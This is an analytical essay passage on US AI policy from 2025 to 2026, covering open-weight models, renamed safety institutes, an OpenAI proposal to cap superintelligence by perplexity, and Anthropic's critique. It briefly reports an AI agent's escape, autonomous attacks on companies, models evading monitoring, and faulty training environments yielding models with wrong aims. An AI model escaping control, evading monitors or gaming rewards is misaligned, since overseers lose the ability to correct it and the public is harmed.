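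After January 2025, competition with China explains more of US policy on open weights than the campaign does. Officials who had never worried about academic freedom began to promote American open models because the alternative was Chinese ones. The courts have also made the policy harder to reverse. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Without the campaign, the United States would quite possibly have the same policy on open weights today, so confidence that the campaign caused it is low.

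### How "safety" left the letterhead

Official names changed faster than the rules did. The British government called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. It was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The American institute replaced "safety" in its name with "standards" and "innovation" in June 2025, and had added "super intelligence" by November 2026.

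The titles of executive orders changed in the same way. The title of Biden's October 2023 order referred to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. The titles of Trump's orders referred to removing barriers in January 2025, a national framework in December 2025, and "innovation and security" in June 2026.

The campaign wanted the word "safety" gone, but it had little to do with the AI summits dropping it. South Korea did so while Biden was president, and France had chosen "action" before Trump won the 2024 election. Each host wanted investment and a summit distinct from the others. The campaign more plausibly had an influence in Washington, where its allies held office, and that conclusion merits medium confidence.

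The new words had some practical effect. The Congressional Research Service summarises the June order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging route for attackers. An official who sees AI this way will test whether a model can break into a bank's computers, but may not think to test whether it follows its developer's instructions.

Trump also kept using the investors' vocabulary after reversing their policy, so that vocabulary is poor evidence of who is making policy. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Six months later, in the opening lines of the order that set up government review of new models, he was still refusing to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation".

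In the latest change, the White House has told agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in documents and on websites, according to a photo caption in GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*, which gives no further detail. The choice is odd because the safety movement did more than anyone to popularise the term, largely through Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about how such a machine might destroy us.

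### Altman and Brockman propose a limit

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Brockman had helped fund the campaign against state AI rules, so the statement is a good test of how much that campaign had settled.

Downes (2026) quotes the statement's two principles in full in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it, and the two men think every leading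 laboratory should promise the same.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward on 22 November along with the company's own figures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The average surprise over N tokens is the loss, and perplexity is a more readable form of it:

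loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. A better model that gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and its loss is about 1.39 rather than 2.08. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text.

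Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty for cheating. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

That is a little harsh, but two of the same people had said more about inspection in an earlier text. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, and that an international authority should inspect and audit any project above a certain level. The Decoder noted at the time that weaker models would be exempt from such standards. The three also thought that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime". In 2026 OpenAI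 was more willing to consider never building superintelligence, but it said less about who would inspect it.

Brockman can hold both positions without contradicting himself, because Leading the Future wanted to stop states from making their own rules, and an agreement among laboratories gives a state nothing to enforce. Critics had noticed a similar gap in April 2026, when OpenAI published a set of policy ideas. Fortune (2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode liked the ideas on auditing and incident reporting but pointed out that OpenAI's leaders were funding the opposite cause.

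There are also reasons to take the change seriously. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training that September "at a real competitive cost", as Altman and Brockman put it, and Brockman had cancelled his second gift to the network. Pachocki had written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the same article, Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's Action Plan and now worked at OpenAI, imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and answer to nobody. OpenAI asked for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". All this came within months of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI said its pause followed an agent's escape. There is high confidence that accidents and new capabilities caused the change of tone.

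Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures back to 2023 and offered to work on shared measures. He then gave three reasons why loss alone would make a bad limit.

Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

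A developer could also easily cheat the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as good. And a cap on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

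Kaplan would also track what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, an independent comparison of the two positions, Lorica (2026) also calls for more attention to automated research and monitoring. These are fair corrections, but neither company has agreed to a number, and better measurement would not oblige anyone to slow down.

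Two of the most valuable companies in the industry were arguing publicly about how to measure a slowdown. The effective accelerationists had spent four years trying to make such discussion disreputable, and had failed. The investors were more successful, because the laboratories were discussing limits they would set for themselves.

### Which outcome of a crisis is this?

In their sixteenth proposition, Fligstein and McAdam list four ways a crisis in a field can end. The old order may return with adjustments, usually enforced by the state and to the challengers' disadvantage. The field may break down into unorganised space. It may split into several fields whose members no longer compete over the same things. Or challengers may build a coalition and create a new field.

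AI policy was new in 2023, so it had no old order in the full sense. The closest equivalent was developers' freedom to release a model when they judged it ready. If that counts as the old order, the first outcome fits the United States best. Developers still have the legal right to decide when to release a model, but California now requires disclosures, and developers consult the federal government informally before a major release. The federal government imposed this consultation without involving the safety non-profits.

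"Breakdown" describes a few weeks in June 2026, when nobody could say what the policy was, but not December, when the industry had more lobbyists, standards and official reviews than ever. "Partition" does not fit, because Fligstein and McAdam use it to mean that rivals stop fighting over the same ground. Brussels, Sacramento and Washington each have their own rules, but the same companies answer to all three governments, and Congress is arguing about whether one should override another.

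The possible outcome that most deserves attention is a new coalition. Fligstein and McAdam think a field is most likely to be transformed by some combination of an unusually severe shock, the defection of incumbents or their outside allies, and united opposition from nearly all the challengers. Models that can attack other companies on their own are a fairly severe shock. Altman, Brockman and Amodei have gone some way towards defecting, and so has the Trump administration, in its own way.

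The challengers are divided. Many of the limits that safety campaigners want would hurt small open-model developers, and the campaigners disagree about whether to trust Anthropic. It is too early to be confident that the old order has returned for good, because the President's task force has yet to report and a Democratic Congress has yet to sit.
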